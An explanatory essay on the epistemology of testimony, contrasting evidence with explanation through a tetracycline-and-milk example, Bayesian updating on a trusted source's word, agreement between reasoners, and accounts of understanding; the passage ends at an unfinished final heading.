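# Why People Ask a Trusted Source for Reasons: Confidence, Understanding and Advice

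## Two things a person may want when asking "why?"

People know most of what they know because somebody told them. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the sun or run a drug trial. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning something by being told it, whether in speech, in writing or by a machine's output. People who accept what they are told often still ask "why?", even of a source they would never think of doubting. What they want when they ask is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief, and also for the philosophy of science, probability theory and experimental psychology.

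A doctor prescribes tetracycline, an antibiotic, and tells the patient not to take it with milk. The patient trusts her completely and intends to follow her advice, but he still asks why. She might answer, "Trials show that far less of it gets into the blood that way." Or she might answer, "Calcium in the milk binds the drug in the gut, so you absorb less of it."

Both answers are sound. *Oral Tetracycline-Class Drugs in Dermatology* (Tao, Prajapati and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on how food affects this family of antibiotics. In one study it cites, milk cut the absorption of tetracycline by 65%, food by 46% and iron by 81%. The drug binds metal ions such as calcium and iron, and the gut absorbs the resulting complexes poorly. According to the review's figures, a patient who takes 250 mg every six hours with meals has about 2.4 micrograms of tetracycline per millilitre of serum,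 compared with 4.5 for a fasting patient. The lower level is too weak for the less susceptible bacteria, so it may fail to stop the infection. This is why patients are usually told to take the drug at least an hour before a meal or two hours after one, an instruction that appears in *Tetracyclines*, a 2022 review for dermatologists.

The trial result is a reason for believing, or "evidence" in everyday language, because it shows that the claim is true or likely. The binding of calcium is the reason why, meaning the fact that makes the claim true or brings it about, and stating it gives an explanation. Evidence affects credence, which is how confident someone is in a claim, as a number between 0 and 1. A person with a credence of 0.5 that milk interferes with tetracycline thinks it as likely as not, and the 65% figure should raise his credence well above that.

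The doctor is a trusted source, meaning a person or system that the hearer takes to be reliable and honest on the question at hand. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025), a short essay on trust and understanding, centres on a similar doctor, who is competent, honest and well disposed to her patients. Because the definition depends on the hearer's view of the source, a trusted source can still be a bad one. The trust may also be limited to certain subjects, as when a patient trusts a doctor on medicine but not on tax law. When the patient adopts the doctor's view because it is the doctor's, that is deference. A pharmacist who has worked through the chemistry and agrees with the doctor holds the same belief without deferring.

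### How the two come apart

A falling barometer is a good reason to believe a storm is coming, but it is not part of the reason the storm comes. Both result from a change in the air, and neither causes the other, so holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

Like the barometer reading, the doctor's statement about the milk is excellent evidence, but it has no effect on what calcium does in the patient's gut. *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, by the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1978), makes the point with a newspaper account of an accident. A reader can infer many details of the collision from the article, and the article may even report the explanation, but it is not what explains the crash. Likewise, any source may pass on an explanation, but the source's vouching for a claim is only evidence for that claim.

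Evidence of this sort can be very strong without explaining why something happens. Salmon gives the example of mariners who knew, long before Newton, that the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon. He adds that they rightly believed they did not understand why the sea rose and fell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most philosophical accounts of explanation allow that a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported but explain nothing.

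A person can also have an explanation for something that isn't true. In 1593 reports spread of a seven-year-old boy in Silesia who had grown a golden tooth. *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, on the website Museum of Hoaxes, recounts that Jakob Horst, a professor of medicine, examined the tooth by rubbing it on a touchstone, a dark stone on which soft metals leave a trace, and satisfied himself that the gold was real. He did not test whether the tooth had grown that way. He then wrote a 145-page treatise attributing it to astrological causes, including an unusual alignment in the heavens when the boy was born. According to the same site's *Hoaxes Throughout History*, chewing eventually wore the gold away and exposed a thin layer of metal that somebody had skilfully fitted over the tooth. *Diagnosis, controversy, and technique*, an article on the case, reports that the story became a stock philosophical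 warning against religious trickery, used most famously by the French writer Fontenelle.

Strictly speaking, a false claim has no reason why, since there is no fact for anything to bring about. Horst's story only had the form of an explanation. It was close to what Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), calls a potential explanation, an argument with the form of an explanation whose premises need not be true. His example is the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The theory offered an explanation of some features of combustion, though chemists have since discarded it. But combustion was real, while Horst was using the planets to explain something that had not happened.

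Milk interferes much less with doxycycline than with tetracycline, although the two drugs belong to the same family and Tao and colleagues describe the whole family as binding calcium. When people took a 150 mg delayed-release doxycycline tablet with a fatty meal that included milk, their total exposure to the drug was the same as on an empty stomach. With the 100 mg tablet, it fell by 13%. Patients may take doxycycline with food or milk if it upsets their stomachs. Part of the difference seems to be that the later drugs in the family dissolve more readily in fat, which, according to *Tetracyclines*, improves their absorption and makes them less prone to bind metals. A person told only that "calcium binds it in the gut" would find the explanation equally good for both drugs, and could not tell without measurements that the effect is much smaller for doxycycline.

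### One sentence, two jobs

The doctor gave evidence and an explanation in separate answers, but one sentence often provides both. Suppose a second patient suspects that the rule about milk is an old wives' tale. If he knows some chemistry, "calcium binds the drug" is evidence for the rule, because he would expect the gut to absorb the bound drug badly. The trusting patient, who already believed the rule, learns from the same words why it holds.

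Hempel held that any adequate answer to the question of why something is the case must also be a potential answer to the question of what grounds there are for believing it. This follows from his account of explanation. In its basic form, an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises state some particular facts and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing up one day and set some hot glasses upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while and then shrank back. Dewey's explanation was that cool air trapped in the glasses expanded as the hot glass warmed it, then contracted as everything cooled. Anyone who had known those facts and the laws about gases beforehand could have used them as grounds for predicting what the bubbles would do.

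A good explanation can usually double as evidence, but plenty of good evidence explains nothing, as the barometer example suggests. Salmon has a sharper example, since it involves a genuine law. Someone blows up an air mattress of a known size to a known pressure at a known temperature. From these figures and the gas law, one can deduce how much air went in. But the pressure in the mattress now does not explain why that much air went in earlier. If anything, the amount of air explains the pressure. Salmon took such cases as a reason to doubt that explanations are arguments at all, and to look for causes instead. The difference between evidence and explanation holds whether or not he was right about that.

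This is why the bare question "why?" is ambiguous. English uses "because" to give both evidence and causes. "There will be a storm, because the barometer is falling" gives the speaker's evidence, while "there will be a storm because a cold front is coming in" gives the cause, and the grammar doesn't mark the difference. The doctor has to guess which her patient is asking for, and she may also have to rule out other readings. Salmon points out that many why-questions ask for a justification, as when an employee wants to know why a colleague got the larger raise, and some, like Job's, ask for consolation.

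### Where the distinction comes from

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguished understanding a fact from understanding the reason why, and showed that two valid arguments built from the same materials can differ on this point. His example is the planets, which, unlike the stars, do not twinkle. In the first argument, the planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. This proves the fact but does not give the reason why, "for it is not because they do not twinkle that they are near". In the second, the planets are near, and what is near does not twinkle, so the planets do not twinkle. This argument gives the reason why, because the planets' nearness is responsible for their not twinkling. Aristotle makes the same point about the moon, since the way it waxes shows that it is a sphere, but it waxes that way because it is a sphere.

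Aristotle also said that people seek the fact before the reason. Once they know that the moon is in eclipse, they stop asking whether it is and start asking why. Occasionally one look answers both questions. In Aristotle's example, an observer on the moon would see the earth blocking the light and would not need to ask either. Sometimes one person knows the fact and another knows the reason. Aristotle says it is the physician's job to know that circular wounds heal more slowly, and the geometer's to know why. The physician is in roughly the same position as the patient with the tetracycline, because he can act on what he knows but someone else has the explanation.

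Later writers found the same ambiguity in the word "reason". Leibniz's *New Essays*, written in 1704, uses it for a truth that leads people to accept a less familiar one, but above all for the cause "not only of our judgment, but also of the truth itself". The calcium would be a reason in the second sense, while the trial result would be one only in the first.

Hempel gave the modern version of the distinction. Some why-questions are explanation-seeking, such as why the planets move in elliptical orbits. Others are reason-seeking, or epistemic. If a speaker announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, or that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music, a listener who replies "Why should this be so?" wants grounds for the assertion. One can tell the two kinds apart by whether the questioner presupposes that the claim is true. Someone seeking an explanation normally does, while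 someone seeking reasons does not and could ask less misleadingly, "Why should it be believed that p?"

In *Other Minds* (1946), J. L. Austin noticed that people ask "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe?", but never "Why do you know?" or "How do you believe?". When asked pointedly, the question about knowledge suggests that the other person may not know at all, while the question about belief suggests that they ought not to believe it. But people may also ask either question out of "respectful curiosity", so the wording alone doesn't show whether they are making a challenge.

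The replies vary too. Asked how he knows that there is a bittern (a marsh bird with a booming call) at the bottom of the garden, a man might say that he grew up in the fens, that the keeper reported it, or that he can tell from the booming. The first answer gives a credential, while the last points to a feature of the particular case. The doctor could likewise mention her training in pharmacology or cite the 65%, though a patient who trusts her presumably already assumes she has the training. Austin also cautions that people, including experts of every sort, often know things quite well but can scarcely say what they know them from, as when they recognize a surly look or the smell of tar.

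The keeper's report is a good answer on Austin's account. Citing an authority who was in a position to know is an ordinary way to show that you know something, and hearers are entitled to trust what people tell them unless they have a concrete reason not to. So if the patient's wife asks how he knows that he should keep the pills away from milk, "my doctor told me" is an adequate answer, but it doesn't answer her if she asks what milk does to the pills.

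This makes the patient's question to the doctor seem rather odd. He has no concrete reason for distrust, and by Hempel's test he is not asking whether the claim is true, since he already believes it. The natural reply is that he wants the explanation. Cardiff University's essay partly supports this by arguing that believing the doctor gives the patient knowledge, but that people sometimes demand more, especially when a lot is at stake. It is less clear what more they want. Salmon raised the difficulty in its most extreme form by imagining a being who knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and who can therefore infer every other fact, past or future. He asked whether such a being would still lack anything. The patient knows far less, but his case raises much the same question. If his trust in the doctor already settles whether the claim is true, what is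 left for him to ask for?

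## How much confidence the evidence adds when the source is trusted

The patient may simply want to be surer. Someone who says he trusts his doctor completely may still think there is a small chance she is wrong, and evidence could remove that doubt. How much doubt he has depends on how reliable she is and how likely the claim seemed before she made it.

### The doctor's word as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. The credence before the evidence is called the prior, and the credence afterwards is called the posterior. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

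Here the evidence is that the doctor said so. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions about medicines and gets a fraction r of them right, whatever the true answer is. She then says "yes" with probability r when the claim is true and with probability 1 − r when it is false, which gives

posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r).

The man who suspected that the rule about milk was an old wives' tale might give it a prior of 10%. If the doctor is right 95% of the time, her affirmation multiplies his odds by r/(1 − r) = 19, from 1:9 to 19:9, which is a credence of about 68%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 equally surprising claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The doctor affirms 95 of the true ones and, by mistake, 45 of the false ones. So 95 of the 140 claims she affirms are true, and nearly a third are false, even though she is an excellent source.

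If she is right 99.9% of the time, the multiplier is 999, and the same man ends up about 99.1% confident. Even conclusive evidence would then add less than one percentage point, compared with 32 in the earlier case. The table shows the hearer's credence after a "yes" for a few other combinations.

| Prior credence | Source right 95% of the time | Source right 99% of the time | Source right 99.9% of the time |
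|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If a hearer thinks a claim has a one in a hundred chance of being true, hearing it from a source who is wrong one time in a hundred leaves him undecided. He can reasonably ask her for evidence without thinking any less of her. The evidence can add less to his confidence when the source is more reliable or the claim is more ordinary.

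Some improbable claims need no evidence, though. People accept a telephone number on a stranger's word, although any particular number was extremely unlikely beforehand. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Suppose a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 1,000. The probability that 79 was drawn rises from one in a thousand to nine in ten, which matches the witness's truthfulness. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports a white ball, the probability rises from one in a thousand to only 9/1008, which is under 1%. The results differ because a witness lying about the number had 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would hardly ever have chosen 79, whereas a witness lying about a black ball could only say "white".

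So the formula with r fits yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the hearer has to ask how likely the source would be to say this particular thing if it were false. In Laplace's example, the witness has a stake in number 79 and would name it one time in nine when lying, which lowers the posterior from 90% to 7.5%. The patient takes his doctor to be honest, but an honest source can also favour one answer. If the doctor tells everyone to avoid milk with every antibiotic, just to be safe, she would have given the warning whether or not milk affected this drug, so it should not change his credence.

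A figure like 99.9% is also hard to be sure of. Suppose the patient thinks his doctor is that reliable in general, but allows a 1% chance that she is only guessing on this question. Her word then raises his confidence from a prior of 10% to about 95%, instead of 99.1%. He would probably still say he trusted her completely, but evidence could now add up to five points.

Asking can also lower his confidence. *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, uses the economist Robin Hanson's result that an ideal reasoner's expected future credence always equals his present credence. If he expected evidence to raise it, he should have raised it already. The patient, at 99.1%, should therefore expect the evidence to leave his confidence about the same on average. It will probably rise by a fraction of a point, but there is a small chance that it will fall a lot. The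 chance that it ends up at 50% or below is under 2%. That risk might justify a question about an operation, but hardly one about milk.

### Arguments and credentials

When the doctor gives her evidence, the patient can't always multiply his odds again. If she is right 95% of the time because she reads the trials, and she then cites the trial she relied on, multiplying again would count that trial twice.

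*Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, uses two pairs of speakers to compare authority with argument. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each assert something surprising about rocks without giving reasons. A listener thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each argue for a surprising claim about physics. David's argument is good and Ernie's is full of gaps, so the listener again gives them 90% and 10%. The listener then asks Barry and Charles for their arguments, and David and Ernie for their credentials. Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. Barry now has little or no advantage over Charles, but David keeps almost all of his advantage over Ernie.

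Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer makes a difference, because night matters only through its effect on the sprinkler. When one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant in this way, the first screens off the second.

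An expert's opinion is supposed to depend on the truth by a similar route. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and the experts believe it because of those arguments. A hearer who knows only that the experts believe it can infer that good arguments probably exist. Once he has the arguments themselves, the experts' belief adds nothing:

P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument).

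The relation doesn't hold the other way round, because the same expert opinion can rest on better or worse arguments. Suppose half of the doctor's claims like the one about milk rest on large trials, and 99% of those are true. The other half rest on habits she picked up from colleagues, and 80% of those are true. On her word alone, the patient should be 89.5% confident. If she mentions a trial, his confidence should rise to 99%, and if she mentions a habit, it should fall to 80%. Once he knows which it is, whether she is a professor or a trainee makes no difference, as long as the trial or the habit is all she has to go on.

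All of this assumes that the hearer can judge the argument. If he can't, Yudkowsky says, the speaker is "simply uttering mystical syllables", and whether to believe them depends on who is speaking. A patient who knows no chemistry can't tell whether "calcium binds the drug" is a good argument. He learns that his doctor has an explanation, but people who are wrong usually have one too, as Jakob Horst did in his 145 pages about the golden tooth. For this patient, the doctor's credentials matter almost as much as they did before the explanation. Many people can judge part of the argument. They can see that a 65% drop in absorption is large, but have to trust that somebody ran the study properly.

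Yudkowsky concedes that authority keeps some weight even for a hearer who follows every step. Judging a step may take decades of experience, and a better authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though he also found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". The point about evidence on the other side seems more serious than the one about experience. A doctor who cites one trial may have read ten, and her opinion reflects all ten. The trial she cites screens off her opinion only if it is her whole case, and a ten-minute appointment is too short to present the whole case.

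### Two coins

In the examples so far, the patient had no information to add. But hearers often know things their source doesn't. In those cases, even a perfectly honest and rational source can state her conclusion and leave out what they need.

Somebody tosses two fair coins. Ruth sees one, Tom sees the other, and a friend asks them both how likely it is that the coins match. Ruth sees heads. Tom's coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so she says 50%. Tom says 50% for the same reason. They agree, but neither has learned anything from the other, because each would have said 50% whichever side had come up. If Ruth had said "mine is heads", Tom would have known whether the coins matched.

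Economists and computer scientists have used this structure in several forms. In *Agreeing to Agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2003) describe two firms that estimate the chance that they are both in the same position, when each knows only whether it is making a profit itself. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use two random bits and call such pieces of evidence complements, meaning that neither is informative without the other. Seeing one coin leaves the expected squared error of someone's estimate at 1/4 if he has not seen the other coin, but cuts it from 1/4 to zero if he has.

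A patient with a rash might know which of two drugs he took, but not which of them causes rashes. His doctor might know which one causes rashes, but be unable to tell from his notes which one he took. Each would put the chance that the drug caused the rash at 50%. If they shared only those percentages, they would both stay at 50%, but either could settle the matter by telling the other what they know about the drugs.

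Two pieces of evidence are substitutes, the opposite of complements, when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two readings from the same thermometer. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when two people's evidence consists of substitutes, in a strict sense that they define, and the two nearly agree, their estimates are also close to the one they would reach by pooling everything they know. Sharing their evidence as well as their conclusions would then change their estimates little. But a hearer who has only the conclusion may be unable to tell whether the evidence consists of substitutes or complements.

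Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then their credences must be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such reasoners can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their credences, each revising in response to the other's announcement. If there are finitely many possibilities, they must end up with the same credence, but it need not be the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. In the coin example, Ruth and Tom already agree in Aumann's sense, so announcing their credences would leave them both at 50%, although their combined evidence would settle the answer at either 0% or 100%.

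Ideal reasoners can learn a surprising amount from numbers alone. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the same two economists construct a conversation in which the speakers take turns saying "one quarter", four times in total, and then both say "three quarters". After the opening announcement, each "one quarter" lets the listener rule out some possibilities in which the speaker would already have been certain.

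Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis add that cases like the coins are rare. In their set-up, with probability 1, ideal reasoners who exchange credences reach in a single step the same credences they would reach by exchanging evidence. The coin example depends on an exact tie. Suppose both coins are slightly bent and land heads 51% of the time. Ruth now gives a 51% chance of a match if she sees heads and 49% if she sees tails. Tom can work out from her number what she saw, so he knows whether the coins match.

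That caveat is little help to actual people. Ruth would have to state her credence to the nearest percentage point, but most people in her position would say "about fifty-fifty". Tom would have to know about the bend, and know that Ruth knew about it too. More generally, he would need to know beforehand what number she would give for every observation she might have made. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single mistake in these inferences makes the whole process fail.

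Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that someone who wants to apply Bayes' rule to the opinions of two other people on just two claims, with everyone's credences in steps of 0.1, has to keep track of over 300,000 possibilities. He also needs prior expectations about what each person will say, and he can't have any about a particular person he has only just met. Aaronson found that the number of messages two people need to exchange to reach approximate agreement does not grow with the amount they know. However, the length of the calculation in his procedure grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the gap they will tolerate between their estimates. If they want to be within 0.1 of each other, 1/ε⁶ is a million.

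Dai concludes that the two people would find it much easier to tell each other what they know. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg reach a similar conclusion about a method for merging two people's opinions on a series of coin tosses. The method can recover the other person's evidence perfectly, but only if he states his probability for every possible sequence of heads and tails. Those probabilities usually reveal his evidence anyway, so it would be simpler to ask him what he saw.

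One exception is when the trusted source is an expert, which *Rational Dialogues* defines as someone whose credence would not change even if she learned everything the hearer knows. The hearer can then adopt her credence without adjusting it. A doctor may be an expert in this sense about milk and tetracycline in general, but she is less likely to be one about a particular patient's rash.

### Two advisers who agree

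A listener who gets a second opinion has a similar problem, since he has to combine two conclusions without knowing how they are related. Suppose he starts at 50% on whether a treatment will help him, and two advisers each put the chance at 80%. If they relied on independent evidence, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both read only the same trial, the second adviser adds nothing and the listener should stay at 80%.

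Laplace has the first calculation. For a question with two equally likely answers, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* multiplies the witnesses' chances of being right and divides by that product plus the product of their chances of being wrong. Easwaran and colleagues propose the same formula as a rule of thumb for people who hear each other's credences p and q:

new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

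Suppose two people watch a horse race and each comes away 80% sure that the same horse won. When they compare notes, both should become more confident. The multiplying rule puts them at 0.64/0.68, or about 94%, whereas averaging their opinions, as many philosophers had recommended, would leave them both at 80%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, the multiplying rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

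Laplace required that the witnesses have no "secret agreement". This condition matters a lot when the witnesses agree on something specific. He imagines two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability is 2079/2080, because two independent liars would rarely pick the same wrong number. But if they had agreed on their story beforehand, their matching answers would be unsurprising even if both were lying.

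Advisers can be dependent without conspiring, since they may have gone to the same medical school or read the same review. They often share only some of their evidence, and then the right answer may be between 80% and 94%. Suppose the odds start even, both advisers have read a trial that doubles them, and each has also seen patients of their own whose results double them again. Each adviser says 80%. The hearer should count the trial once and each set of patients once, which makes the odds 8 to 1, or 89%.

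The combined evidence can also justify less confidence than either adviser reports. Suppose the trial they both read multiplied the odds by 16, but each adviser's own patients did badly, which divided the odds by four. Each adviser still says 80%. Taken together, though, the two sets of poor results cancel out the trial, and the hearer should be back at 50%. Two honest, competent people have told him 80%, and he can't choose between 94%, 89%, 80% and 50% until he asks what evidence they used.

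The error can become much larger with more advisers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a social media platform that shows every user the same AI prediction of whether a news story is true, along with the judgments of earlier users. Each report is weighted by the logarithm of r/(1 − r), where r is the chance that the report is right, so that the weights of independent reports add up. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a user's own impression is right 60% of the time, the prediction carries as much weight as about 3.4 personal impressions. The first user should therefore follow the AI, whatever her own impression. Her judgment then gives the next user no new information, so he and everyone after him should follow the AI too. Even if a thousand users agree, the chance that they are right is still 80%, but someone who thought their judgments were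 independent would be practically certain that they were right.

Real users behave less uniformly. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, most people gave the AI too little weight to follow its judgment alone, while a minority followed it immediately. A later reader who sees only the final tally cannot tell who judged the story and who copied the AI.

### News that comes later

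A conclusion may be good enough when it is given but cause trouble later. A doctor tells her patient that she is 90% sure his infection is bacterial. The next morning he hears that the laboratory mixed up its samples that week. The mix-up is a defeater, new information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. It makes any test result from that week worthless, but it is not evidence that the infection is viral.

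How far the patient should revise depends on how the doctor reached 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If she had no idea before the test and the result alone took her to 90%, he should go back to 50%. If she reached 90% by examining him and never looked at the test, the news from the laboratory gives him no reason to revise. If the examination and the test each multiplied the odds by three, he should drop to 75%. He should even go up if his symptoms were so typical that they gave odds of 27 to 1, and the doctor came down to 9 to 1 because the test pointed mildly towards a virus. Without the test, he should be at 96%.

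Pettigrew and Weisberg begin from much the same position, that of a patient who has learned what his doctor thinks is causing his symptoms, but not the test data behind her view. He could go back and ask, but by then the doctor may be on holiday or may have forgotten how much she relied on the test. A more basic difficulty is that he might not realize he has anything to ask about. If he never knew there was a test, he won't see the relevance of a local news story about a mix-up at the laboratory, and he will remain 90% confident in the diagnosis.

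A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose two people start with no idea how a coin is biased. One has seen a single toss, which landed heads, and the other has seen 298 tosses, of which 199 landed heads. Laplace's rule for such cases is to add one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, then divide the first sum by the second. Both people should therefore put the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three. If the coin then lands tails three times running, the person who had seen one toss should drop to one in three, while the other should barely move, from 66.7% to 66.0%. Someone told only "two in three" would not know how far to lower their estimate.

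The patient who asks "What are you basing that on?" may therefore fully accept the 90% and have no interest in how bacteria got into his chest. He wants to know what his belief is based on so that he can combine it with a second opinion or correct it if something turns out to be wrong. His question would count as a request for an explanation under Hempel's test, because he already believes the claim, but he wants the evidence.

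## What it takes to understand why something is so

The patient might already be as confident as he sensibly can be that he shouldn't take the drug with milk, and know which trials support this. He could still ask what milk does to the drug, though it isn't obvious how the answer would help him, since he is going to skip the milk anyway.

Socrates raises a puzzle like this in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the early fourth century BC. He compares two guides on the road to Larissa, a city in Thessaly. One has travelled the road and knows the way, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Socrates says the second man will guide people just as well, and Meno wonders why anybody values knowledge more highly. Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures supposedly ran away unless their owners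 tied them down. True opinions do a lot of good while they stay, he says, but they soon escape from a person's mind unless he ties them down by working out the reason. Once tied down, they become knowledge.

The patient could lose his opinion in this way. A neighbour mentions that her doctor told her to take her antibiotic with milk. Her drug is doxycycline, for which milk matters much less, but he doesn't know that, and he starts to wonder whether his own doctor was being fussy. If he knew that calcium reacts with his drug, he could at least ask whether it reacts the same way with hers. But knowing the trial result, that milk cut the absorption of tetracycline by 65%, would keep him confident about as well, because it would give him a good reason to ignore what the neighbour does with a different pill. So stability can't be all that an explanation adds, because evidence can supply it too.

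### What a person who understands can do

Recent philosophers have looked more at what an explanation enables people to do. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) holds that someone understands why a claim is true when they believe the claim, believe the right reason for it, and grasp that reason. She describes this grasp as six abilities that the person must be able to exercise in suitable circumstances. The table applies these abilities to the rule about milk.

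| Hills's ability | The patient with the tetracycline |
|---|---|
| Follow an explanation that someone else gives | When the doctor says that calcium binds the drug in the gut, he sees how that would keep it out of his blood. |
| Give the explanation in his own words | He tells his wife, "The calcium in milk sticks to the medicine, and then my gut can't take it in." |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | If he had heard about the calcium but not the rule, he could have worked out that milk would weaken the dose. |
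| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | When he learns that iron binds the drug as well, he concludes that he should keep his iron tablets away from it. |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | If someone mentions only that milk weakens the drug, he picks out the calcium as the culprit, and not the fat or the sugar. |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | When he hears that a chalk-based antacid weakens the drug too, he works out that this is because chalk contains calcium. |

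A patient could know everything in the doctor's answer and still be unable to do most of this. Emily Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, quotes Hills's example of someone who has read a book about a cat called Tibbles. The reader knows from the book that Tibbles is a cat and a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. Hills points out that he may still be unable to draw these connections himself. If so, he could meet another cat and not know whether it was a mammal.

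Hills also holds that nobody can understand why something is so unless it is so. So Jakob Horst didn't understand why the boy had grown a golden tooth, however fluently he explained it, because the boy hadn't grown one.

People can have these abilities to different degrees. The patient who extends the explanation from milk to iron tablets will get the right answer, but he will go wrong if he extends it to doxycycline. How well he understands the rule depends partly on how far he can extend the explanation before he gets a wrong answer.

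Understanding why something is so may not require putting the explanation into words. A man who has lost his speech after a stroke could still sort the safe drinks from the unsafe ones. Hills discusses an objection of this sort, that someone might understand without having any language, and Sullivan thinks the objection is on the right track.

Stephen Grimm, another philosopher whom Sullivan quotes, puts it more simply. To understand why something happened is to see how it depended on other things, so a person who understands can usually say what would have happened if those things had been different. For example, if the patient drank his milk two hours after the pill, his gut would already have absorbed much of the drug. If a dairy took the calcium out of the milk, the milk should do far less harm. If the doctor injected the drug, it would hardly come into contact with the milk in his gut.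 Someone who knew only the 65% figure couldn't work out any of this, because the figure comes from people who swallowed the drug with ordinary milk.

Some what-if questions can be answered without understanding, though. The mariners who knew that the tides followed the moon could have said how high the water would have come if the moon had been full that night, because they had seen plenty of full moons. To say how high it would come if the moon were twice as heavy, they would have needed to know what the moon does to the sea.

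### The child and the house fire

Philosophers have tested these accounts on a case that Duncan Pritchard introduced in 2010. A house burns down, and an investigator tells the owner that faulty wiring caused the fire. The owner tells his young daughter. She has good reason to trust her father, so she now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but she has no idea how wiring could start one.

Sullivan changes the cause of the fire to a box of old nine-volt batteries. The father remembers touching his tongue to a battery as a boy and feeling a jolt, so he can see how one might give off a spark. His daughter knows only that there are batteries all over the house and that none has ever started a fire.

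The daughter can state the reason as accurately as her father can. A patient who knows no chemistry is in the same position when he repeats his doctor's explanation that calcium binds the drug. The explanation doesn't help him work out whether he can have yoghurt.

### Whether telling can pass understanding on

Hills thinks that people usually can't acquire understanding just by listening to somebody. A speaker passes on a claim, but understanding consists partly of abilities, which people develop by practising them. She compares understanding to knowing how to do something, since it is hard to learn to swim or ride a bicycle from a description. On this view, the father can tell his daughter the fact about the wiring, but she has to develop the ability to use it herself.

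Kenneth Boyd replies, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2020), that philosophers have underestimated the hearer's part in testimony. Even to learn a plain fact, a hearer has to interpret the speaker's words using concepts and beliefs he already has. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the hearer's own background contributes significantly to the state of mind he ends up in, and deferential when the speaker contributes nearly everything. He argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of understanding.

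Boyd uses "source" to mean more than a cause. A smack on the head might jolt someone into a realization, but it would not be a source of understanding. Boyd also excludes cases where a speaker supplies a fact and the hearer later uses it to work out the rest for himself, because the hearer's justification has to come from the act of telling.

In earlier work, Boyd distinguished easy understanding from difficult understanding. If a neighbour explains that the bakery is shut because the baker is at a funeral, almost anybody understands at once. Other explanations, including many in mathematics, take long effort to understand. Some are easy only for people with the right training, such as "Calcium binds the drug", which a chemist understands easily but a child would find difficult. Federica Malfatti and Allan Hazlett have also argued that telling can sometimes pass on understanding.

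The house fire gives some support to both sides. The father, like his daughter, learned the cause by listening to somebody, and he came away understanding it. Hills can say that he did the last part himself, and Boyd can say that he did it using the investigator's words. To that extent they disagree about what to call "passing on". But the case does show that understanding differs from ordinary knowledge. One sentence from a trustworthy speaker gave father and daughter the same knowledge, but only the father, who already knew something about electricity, gained any understanding from it. An adviser who wants her listener to understand, as Christoph Jäger's "Socratic authority" does, therefore has to find out what he already knows.

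### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

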